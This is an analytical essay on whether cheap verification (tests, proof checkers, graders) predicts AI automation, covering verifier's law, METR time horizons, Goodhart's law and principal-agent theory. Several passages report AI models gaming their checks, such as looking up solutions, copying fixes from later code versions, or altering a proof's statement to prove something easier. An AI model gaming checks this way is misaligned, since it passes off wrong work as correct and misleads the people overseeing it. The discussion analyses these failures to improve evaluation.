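# Passing a check versus doing valuable work: what cheap verification does and does not tell us about automation

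## What a check certifies and what it leaves out

Verifiability is how easily someone can tell whether the result of a task is right. Many forecasts of what artificial intelligence will automate hold that work such as writing code and formal proofs should go first, because a computer can accept or reject the result quickly and at almost no cost. How much we can conclude from such a forecast depends on what passing the check establishes about the work.

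In a hypothetical case, several customers of an accounting program ask for a way to get their data out. In response, a product manager writes a ticket for a button that exports the transactions table as a spreadsheet, and a programmer or an AI system writes the code. An automated test suite presses the button, opens the file and compares its rows and columns with the database, and every test passes. But the customers wanted a monthly summary by department to give their auditors. The export gives them forty thousand raw transactions instead, so they still make the summary by hand.

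A *check*, often called a verifier, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a result, such as this test suite, an answer key, or a proof checker (a program that checks a formal proof line by line). A *pass* is a result that the check accepts. The *stated problem* is the task as written down for the solver and encoded in the check, here the ticket and its tests. The export button is a genuine pass because the code does what the ticket asked. The manager made the mistake earlier, when reading the letters.

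### Checks as rewards

AI developers use checks to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores each one, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. In the basic loop in *ReSyn* (2026), the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. A common method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6, and the model shifts towards whatever the two did differently. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

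Anything that returns a score can serve as a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics and logic, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe how checks are spreading to office work. For instance, a model might have to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel. The grader compares the table with a reference solution, so the score doesn't reflect whether anyone needed the table.

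Whether a result that passes a check is valuable depends on four more questions. Does the check catch every failure to solve the stated problem? Does the stated problem capture what the requester wanted, including unwritten requirements (*fit*)? Was this the right problem to work on (*problem choice*)? And does anyone use the result, and does it add anything to what they already had?

### Breaches that a check misses

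Most practical checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a sound test has a bug, but passing only rules out the kinds of bugs the tests check for. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, write programs for three collections of programming problems. They then compared the results of each problem's public tests with whether the programs were actually correct. About a fifth of the passing programs were wrong on CodeContests, about a quarter on LiveCodeBench, and about two thirds on TACO.

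For the smaller model, the tests rejected 88% of the wrong programs on TACO, only slightly below the 91% on CodeContests. But the published rates imply that only about 6% of the model's attempts on TACO were right, compared with about 25% on CodeContests. That means that out of 1,000 attempts on TACO, about 62 were right and 938 wrong. The tests passed 12% of the wrong ones, about 113, which is nearly twice the number of right ones. So the same quality of check gives much weaker assurance on work that the solver usually gets wrong. If a stronger model's program passed the same tests, it would be more likely to be right, unless the model's training had taught it where the tests have gaps.

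*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect check makes the reward rise while correctness falls. It also shows that what a developer can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the check accepts. The proposed remedy needs outside information from audits that establish whether some results are truly correct. Barber and Denain's interviewees knew this problem from practice. Models had looked up solutions, or found the fix in later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and one founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

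A proof checker leaves far less room for this, but it confirms a proof of whatever statement the file contains, so the person training the model still has to watch what the model proves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a machine proves that code meets a written specification. The average reward reached 0.752 on the training tasks but only 0.539 on the validation tasks. The paper warns that the reward does not distinguish between several behaviours, including satisfying the intended specification and altering the problem to prove something easier.

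*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that training on checks can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass without being correct. That is reasonable if "correct" means "solves the stated problem", which the export button did.

### Building the right product

Software engineers have had words for the export button's failure for over forty years. In 1984, Barry Boehm, who worked at the defence contractor TRW, proposed that developers ask "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", questions that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. He called the first verification and the second validation. His formal definitions, which UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) quotes, are narrower. Verification establishes whether the output of one phase of development meets the requirements set in the previous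 phase, and validation establishes whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Both definitions compare a product with a document, and only the informal validation question covers whether the product is what the customer needs.

NASA's systems engineering handbook uses the wider meaning. Verification there means showing that a product meets each "shall" statement in its approved requirements. Validation means showing that typical users can do what they intended with it under realistic conditions. NASA treats the two as separate processes, even where one test can serve both, and a product goes on to validation after it has been verified. *Product Realization*, a chapter of systems engineering guidance that uses the same terms, reports that many systems complete verification and then run into trouble in validation, though it gives no count. The National Academies'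 *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* notes, in a discussion of the Space Shuttle's software, that "verification" comes from the Latin for truth and "validation" from the Latin for being worth something.

Engineers try to write the customer's wishes into the check, but something usually gets lost. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, urged them to make every requirement testable, since without a clear requirement there is nothing to test against. One of his examples starts from the demand that accuracy "shall be sufficient to support mission planning", which nobody can test. The testable version limits the position error to 50 feet along the orbit and 20 feet off it. This is an improvement because a machine can now do the checking, but the test doesn't show whether 50 feet is good enough for planning a mission. Somebody had to decide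 that beforehand, and if they decided wrongly, every later pass is based on the same mistake.

Boehm reported that on large projects at TRW and IBM, most errors were made in requirements and design, before anyone had begun to write code. These projects date from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the proportions may not hold today. But requirements still come before code, and if a test suite faithfully encodes a mistaken requirement, code that implements the mistake will pass.

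Specifications leave out some of what people want. A researcher at an AI startup told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. Tests that only accept or reject solutions cannot rank the ones that pass. An essay on software quality published by Microsoft says people settle for the specification anyway because software either matches it or does not, whereas judging fitness for use requires deciding who the judge is.

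### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians drew a similar distinction from their consulting work. Statistics textbooks describe two kinds of error, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

One of his cases shows how well hidden it can be. An engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician nineteen numbers, which he described as a sample of particle sizes. He said his method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7, and he wanted to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution cut off at that point. The busy statistician handed him a paper on truncated normal distributions. This answered the question as the engineer had asked it, so any check on whether the statistician had answered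 the question would have passed him. But the nineteen numbers were cut-off sizes fixed by the experiment, not a sample. The data were the percentages of particles larger than each size, which call for a different method. The two men found out only because one of the engineer's calculations landed far outside the range of a printed table.

Kimball blamed poor communication. The researcher leaves things out, perhaps to save the statistician's time, and the statistician does not press him. By that account, the engineer had a real problem but his question misdescribed it. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) broadened the idea in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*. They treat the error as the probability of having worked on a problem other than the one that needed solving, and they analyse it by asking how the value of a problem state changes as one conceives the problem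 differently. This requires comparing problems, which a check on a single answer cannot do because it takes the stated problem as given.

Work can fit a request perfectly even when the problem was poorly chosen. Suppose the accounting customers had asked for exactly the file they got, because a rival product has one and they felt they should have it too. The file would match their request, but the programmer's week would still be wasted. Karl Popper made a similar point about science in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963): "We want more than mere truth: what we look for is interesting truth".

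Even a good solution to a real problem may change nothing, because the auditors already get their summary elsewhere or the customers never find the button. *Worth*, the difference a result makes to the people who use it or build on it, therefore depends on what those people would have had without it. The US Department of Defense assesses worth separately from testing. *Software Acquisition*, from the department's university for procurement staff (DAU), describes a policy that requires a program's sponsor and users to judge at least once a year whether the delivered software brings improvements that are timely and worth the investment. Test results inform that judgement but don't settle it. Evidence of worth also takes longer to gather, since the tests on the export button finish in seconds, while the company may need months to learn whether anyone relies on it.

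### How the losses combine

Suppose that 100 results pass their checks. Of these, 60 fit what the requester wanted, 30 of those 60 address a real need, and people use 20 of those 30. The three shares are 60%, 50% and about 67%. They multiply to 20%, the share of all passing results that meet all three conditions, because each share is measured only among the results that met all the earlier conditions.

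Surveying all 100 passes for each property separately and then multiplying the shares can badly underestimate how many passes have all three. Suppose 45 of the 100 address a real need (the 30 above and 15 that fit poorly), and people use 25 (the 20 above and 5 others that they put up with because they have nothing better). Multiplying 60%, 45% and 25% gives just under 7%, about a third of the true figure. Multiplying the shares treats the properties as independent and so counts the same failures more than once. The properties tend to go together, since a team that knows its customers will probably both read their requests well and pick the requests that matter.

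Suppose that 10 of the 100 passes did not actually solve the stated problem, all of them among the 40 that did not fit, and that a perfect check now rejects them. The solver tries again until it has ten valid passes to replace them. If the replacements fare like the other 90, the number in use rises from 20 to about 22. Keeping the old check but choosing problems better, so that three quarters of the fitting results address a real need instead of half, would raise it to 30. With other numbers, improving the check could help more, and on TACO, where two thirds of the small models' passes were wrong, the check was plainly a weakness. But even a perfect check would fix only the errors in checking. The count also gives the 20 results equal weight, though one of them might be worth more than the other 19 together.

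People who think about automation disagree over how much the later links matter. The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have both argued that verifiability predicts automation, because a machine can practise a task until it succeeds if it can easily check the results. Critics answer that a pass is only a weak proxy for value, used because it is easier to measure, and that it becomes weaker when it is made a target, in line with Goodhart's law. Others accept that there is a gap between passing and value but expect it to close as models get better at judging fit and choosing problems, or expect people to do that part of the work themselves.

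## The case that verifiability predicts automation

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Wei points out that some tasks take far more work to solve than to check. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether people in general do better on it. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition, for example, or thorough test cases for a programming problem.

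Wei's conclusion, which he calls verifier's law, is that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. He adds a flat prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
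3. A machine can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The outcome of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. The check ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

One problem that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can instantly confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping, and the size of the outer hexagon is the score for each valid packing. The fifth condition helps because two poor packings still differ in size, so a system can build on the smaller one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale, has worked on problems like this. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets the five conditions.

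Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on problems it did not train on, since a model that has only memorised its training problems is useless on others. Wei points out that this concern does not apply when the aim is to solve one open problem. A system can work only on that problem and need not be able to solve any others, because the answer is new and potentially extremely valuable.

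His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have so far solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks are therefore good evidence that models master easy-to-check tasks, but they include too few hard-to-check tasks to give more than weak evidence that models do worse on those.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reached nearly the same conclusion in November 2025 from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify it, meaning write down fixed rules for doing it. Typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand all qualified. With neural networks, developers instead write down an objective and train a network to score well on it, so he argues that the best predictor now is whether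 a model can practise the task. This requires an environment that is *resettable* (the model can start again), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automated process can score each attempt). An exercise in building a pivot table meets all three conditions, while negotiating with a supplier meets none, because the supplier remembers the last attempt, each attempt takes weeks, and no program can score the result.

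For tasks that models can't practise, Karpathy thinks developers must hope that skills carry over from other training, or fall back on weaker methods such as imitation. He uses this to explain why AI is far ahead in mathematics and code but behind in creative and strategic work. His conditions are looser than Wei's in one respect, since they require an automatic reward but not one that matches the quality of the result. One of his examples of rapid progress is the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a platform can measure to the second and increase without making viewers better off.

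An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls Karpathy's focus on verifiability a huge step forward but says good checks may be hard to find. The software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have noticed. Each of those facts can be checked, but the checker might have to contact Bray. The essay suggests that verification could prove harder than training the models.

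### Task length as a measure of progress

Much of the evidence about progress on checkable work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025 it proposed a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

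The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

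Horizons have grown quickly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

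### Why easily checked software is so far ahead

Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) makes the most explicit forecast based on whether work can be checked. It singles out software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. Models are especially good at replicating an existing program while making it better in some way, such as faster or more secure.

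The feats he cites include a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some results in cybersecurity, and experiments of his own. In two of these experiments, he set AI agents to work on software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He gave them an hour or two's worth of written guidance and some reminders, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to beating a large closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both programs had low-quality code.

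He estimated that on 1 March, the 50% time horizon on tasks of this class was between a month and several years. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks.

He also thought that on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon was a half or a third of METR's figure. If both estimates are right, the same models have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on their developers' everyday work. The difference may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons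 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt's figures are for 50% success, so the two comparisons don't match exactly.

He gives the same reason as Wei and Karpathy for models' strength on checkable software, that developers can train on a task if they can check it, but he thinks a check also helps while the model is working. The model writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes what fails and runs them again, for as long as the budget lasts. If it makes a bad decision, a later test will probably expose it.

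To separate the two effects, he compares three groups of tasks: easily checked software, tasks that developers can check during training but the model can't easily check for itself, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. His impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If it is right, verifier's law explains the smaller part of the lead, because the law is about training, and the first two groups are equally open to training.

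A commenter on the post suggested that AI also succeeds at these tasks because they are easy to split up and delegate. Suppose a company wanted to copy a program and had a full set of tests, the original to consult, and an endless supply of programmers who each stayed for a few days. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, fix the copy and leave. They would finish the project without anyone understanding the whole of it, and the code would probably be hard to maintain and full of mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, much like the AI versions. Measured by how long each person has to stay, the time horizon of these tasks might be a few days or a week.

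Greenblatt broadly agreed, though he thought that a one-week horizon in this sense could already speed up AI research a lot. If the models did well mainly because the work splits easily, we shouldn't expect them to do as well on a checkable task that one person has to hold in mind as a whole. Greenblatt says that concurrent systems and algorithm-heavy software are substantially harder to build step by step.

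### A forecast for AI research

Greenblatt says these results and the strength of recent models raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. A footnote gives 26% for full automation, which he defines as the point when firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. He puts the chance of *parity* at 30%, meaning that a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He describes his guesses as unstable.

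He reaches these figures even though he thinks little AI research belongs to his class of easily checked tasks. He writes that the experiments are expensive or take judgement to design and interpret. He raised his estimate partly because models had done things sooner than he expected. He also thinks the horizon on checkable software is doubling faster and faster, since a model that can find and fix its own mistakes has no obvious point at which it must stop. He expects very strong engineering to speed up research even while people supply the ideas.

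Developments since April fit that last expectation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment from November, which found capabilities at Anthropic advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. Some forecasters give estimates well above Greenblatt's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of fully autonomous AI research by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

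### The argument step by step

Wei and Karpathy leave the wider forecasting argument implicit. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. If people can measure success at a task, they can optimise for it.
2. A fast, cheap and accurate check measures success at a task.
3. So developers can train AI on any task that has such a check, and AI will soon solve all of those tasks that are solvable.
4. Much valuable work consists of tasks that have such a check, or that people could give one.
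5. When AI has solved the tasks that make up a piece of valuable work, the valuable work is done.
6. So AI will soon automate much valuable work.

The first three steps make up verifier's law. Whether step 4 holds depends on the kind of work, and both the O'Reilly essay and Greenblatt's description of AI research are reasons to doubt that it holds for all work.

In step 3, AI has solved a task when its result passes the check, but in step 5 "solved" means that the valuable work is done. That also depends on fit, problem choice and worth, and the export button already failed on fit.

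Wei's fourth condition requires the check to correlate tightly with the quality of the solution. This covers the problem only if "quality" means quality in the eyes of the person who asked. The condition then assumes fit, and only checks that capture all the unwritten requirements can meet it. Far fewer tasks have such a check, so step 4 becomes doubtful. If "quality" instead means how well the solution solves the stated problem, many more tasks qualify, but step 5 doesn't follow.

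The two meanings are the same for the hexagons, because the person who asks for the smallest outer hexagon wants exactly what the program measures. They differ for the website, where a layperson can see that the pages load and the photos appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or would keep working with a million visitors in an hour.

None of the five conditions concerns whether a problem is worth solving. Packing eleven, twelve or thirteen hexagons meets all five, even if a manufacturer only needs to pack twelve. As Wei says, an unsolved problem can be extremely valuable, but some are unsolved because nobody cared about the answer.

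Karpathy's wording makes step 5 easy to miss. He writes "task/job" throughout, as if whatever is true of a task were true of a job. A bookkeeper's tasks include adding up columns, which computers took over long ago. The job also includes working out why two totals disagree and getting a colleague to find a missing receipt. METR warns against drawing the same inference from its own figures. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, it says, because most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no program can score. METR's tasks also suit someone with little background knowledge, such as a new hire, whereas an experienced employee draws on years of context.

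Even if checkable tasks are automated first, employers may also automate work that is hard to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats automation and verification separately. In its model, a task is automatable if a machine can do it for less than the wage, and affordably verifiable if the cost of checking it is below a separate limit. As computing power grows, more tasks become automatable, while the loss of human experience makes checking more expensive. Companies could then deploy a growing amount of AI work that nobody has verified.

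### The defenders' answer

A defender of the view can accept these points and reply that verifier's law is about what developers can train AI to do. People choose the tasks, and they consider value when they choose. AI companies train models to write code because customers pay for it, and a manager who gives a ticket to a model has usually thought about whether it matters, as she would before giving it to a programmer. On this reading, step 5 only requires that people keep choosing sensibly.

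This defence of the law is reasonable, but it limits the forecast. If people supply the value, they are still doing part of the work, and how much AI speeds up the whole job depends on how long their part takes.

Defenders can add that the set of checkable tasks isn't fixed. People can prepare answer keys and tests in advance, as Wei says, and better models may need less help. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) suggests that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of current models' abilities as because of the task itself.

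Supporters of this view can also point out that AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics since Wei wrote, and that METR's recent work supplies some of the comparison his list of benchmarks lacked. METR's new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include much longer tasks than before and some that call for judgement. As Wei and Karpathy predicted, some abilities are still improving exponentially while models remain weaker on judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

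*MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests the kind of coding work that impressed Greenblatt. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the copy's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The benchmark's developers believe a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

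The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with a score of 56%, though every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The original programs are open-source, so the models had probably seen some of them in training. But the models succeeded on several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they had memorised.

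These results strongly support the first three steps of the argument. They are less relevant to step 5, because gotree's original developers had already decided what the toolkit should do, and biologists who want it can download the original. Epoch AI expects the ability to carry over to code that models have never seen. But if nobody has written the program yet, there is no original to compare the outputs with, so someone first has to decide what the outputs should be.

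## The case that a pass is only a proxy for value

Critics of the forecast doubt that solved tasks translate into finished, valuable work. Their argument is older than AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter wording, based on one by Keith Hoskin, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was exam grades. The more a university expects every student to get an upper second, the less anyone can learn about a particular student from the grade. The mathematician Terence Tao has since applied Goodhart's law to AI in mathematics.

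English hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. Managers also brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere while the government was measuring. Reclassifying the trolleys made the figures misleading. The extra staff may really have helped doctors see emergency patients sooner, but patients whom the target didn't cover had their operations cancelled.

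### A faulty check and a silent one

A check can fall short in two ways that people often treat as one. It is *faulty* if it accepts results that don't solve the stated problem, either because the solver gamed it or because its author made a mistake. Even an accurate check is *limited* to what it was meant to measure.

In formal verification, a prover confirms that code meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that the prover never receives the plain-English requirement behind the specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Every Dafny example that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

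*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a bug in security software that AI agents wrote. One routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest set of parameters. The code passed its proofs and the tests for that set. Only tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

The prover made no error in either case, but the check was still faulty because the specification, which is part of the check, allowed programs that broke the requirement. People can repair such faults by comparing the specification with the requirement. *claimcheck* automates part of this comparison by having a model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement. The comparison is still difficult, and *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes existing ways of scoring how well a generated specification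 matches the user's intent as limited.

Suppose somebody repairs the FrodoKEM specification so that every program that passes the check meets the standard for all parameter sets. Passing still wouldn't show whether anyone needed another implementation of FrodoKEM. The critics' objection to step 5 rests on this limitation, because it would remain even if the check were perfect. Evidence that models game their tests, by contrast, is a reason to build better tests.

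### Rewarding one part of a job

Silence would do little harm if workers carried on with the unmeasured part of a job regardless. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why they may not. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. In its simplest form, the model works like this:

1. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures.
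2. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, *a*, for each unit of measured performance.
3. Effort has a personal cost, but she enjoys teaching up to a point, so she does some of both even without a bonus.
4. She adds effort to each part until one more unit costs her as much as it earns her, which is *a* for basic skills and nothing for thinking.
5. If the two parts compete for her time and energy, a bigger bonus makes her do more of the first and less of the second.

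If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus is

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂*k*,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school, and *k* is how many units of thinking she drops for each unit of basic skills she adds. Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 16. If she drops half a unit, the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2, a fifth of what basic skills are worth. If she drops three quarters of a unit, it is −2, and a school that can't sensibly pay for lower scores should pay no bonus at all. Random error in the scores weakens the case for a bonus further, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck. But if the two kinds of teaching help each other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger.

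The home contractor is an extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done without that attention is worth nothing to her. Because he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, any bonus for speed, however small, would lead him to spend all of them on speed. It is best to pay him a fixed wage, for which he will work a reasonable week and divide his time as she asks. This would still be true if she could measure the completion date more precisely.

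Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, though delays are frequent. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor its quality.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluation covers. Let *w* be how much a dimension matters to people, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The system gives a covered dimension the weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* and an uncovered one only (1 − *λ*)*w*. If *λ* is 0.8, an uncovered dimension gets a fifth of its true weight. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered dimensions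 generally get less effort than they should.

"Less than they should" means less than under an ideal division of the same budget, so the qualities that checks don't cover need not get worse over time. Under the usual assumption that the first bit of effort on any dimension is very productive, a larger budget raises the effort on every dimension, including those the checks don't cover. A stronger model could therefore write more maintainable code than its predecessor, even if its developers reward only passing tests and it still puts too little effort into maintainability.

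The result also doesn't apply if quality has only one dimension, as in Wei's hexagon problem, or if the evaluation covers every dimension. Wang and Huang think formal verification could achieve full coverage, but for FrodoKEM it would cover only the dimensions in the standard.

### Optimising an incomplete list

An incomplete objective can leave things worse than they were at the start, which is a more serious problem than underinvestment. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this happens. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, a system pursues an objective that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

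Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The system maximises only the sum of the first two. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are 0. The system's objective rises throughout, from 2 to about 14. Someone who checked the site early would see both the total and the objective rising, and conclude that the objective was good.

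Their theorem shows that the loss can be as large as you like, under these conditions:

- The objective never changes, always rises when one of the attributes it mentions rises, and leaves out at least one attribute. The system pursues it to the limit.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. This tends to happen when each attribute matters less the more of it there is.
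- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough. The website's scores stop at 0, which is why its total doesn't fall below 14.

A test suite that only accepts or rejects doesn't meet the theorem's first condition, because once every test passes, the system gains nothing by sacrificing anything else. A graded score can meet it, so Wei's fifth condition, that a check should rank solutions, brings the check closer to what the theorem covers.

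Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposed remedies include holding the unmentioned attributes where they are, which is hard when nobody has listed them, and revising the objective regularly. If the system wastes nothing and the objective contains the attributes that matter most at the time, optimizing it is sure to help for a while, and people can change the objective before it stops helping. Software teams do something similar when they review last week's release before writing the next ticket.

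### Choosing the best of a hundred

A check can also mislead when somebody uses it to choose among finished results, even if the system does not change how it spends its effort. Let the value of a result be *V* = *M* + *U*, where *M* is the part that the check measures and *U* is everything else. *M* and *U* are jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviations 1 and *s*, and correlation *r*.

On average, *U* is *rs* points higher for each additional point of *M*. A result with *M* = *m* therefore has an expected value of *m* + *rsm*, or *m*(1 + *rs*).

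A developer generates 100 results and keeps the one with the highest *M*. The largest of 100 such draws is about 2.5 on average, by the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The table compares this choice with choosing on *V* itself. A result picked at random has an expected value of 0.

| *s* | *r* | Expected value, choosing by *M* | Expected value, choosing by *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
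| 1 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.50 | 7.91 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 6.61 |

When *U* is independent of *M*, choosing by the check gains 2.5 for any *s*. That is about 70% of the possible gain when *s* = 1, but less than a third when *s* = 3, because the check then misses most of the variation in value. Choosing by the check does harm only if *rs* is below −1, as in the last row. This requires the unmeasured part to vary more than the measured part and to be negatively correlated with it.

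That is also exactly the condition for *M* and *V* to be negatively correlated among all 100 results, before anyone selects. So in this model, selecting harder magnifies whatever effect the measure already had, but never turns a good measure into a harmful one.

The sign of *r* depends on why the results differ. If some programmers are more capable than others, code that passes more tests will probably be better in other ways too, so *r* is positive. If the programmers are equally capable and differ only in where they put their effort, the competition that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe makes *r* negative.

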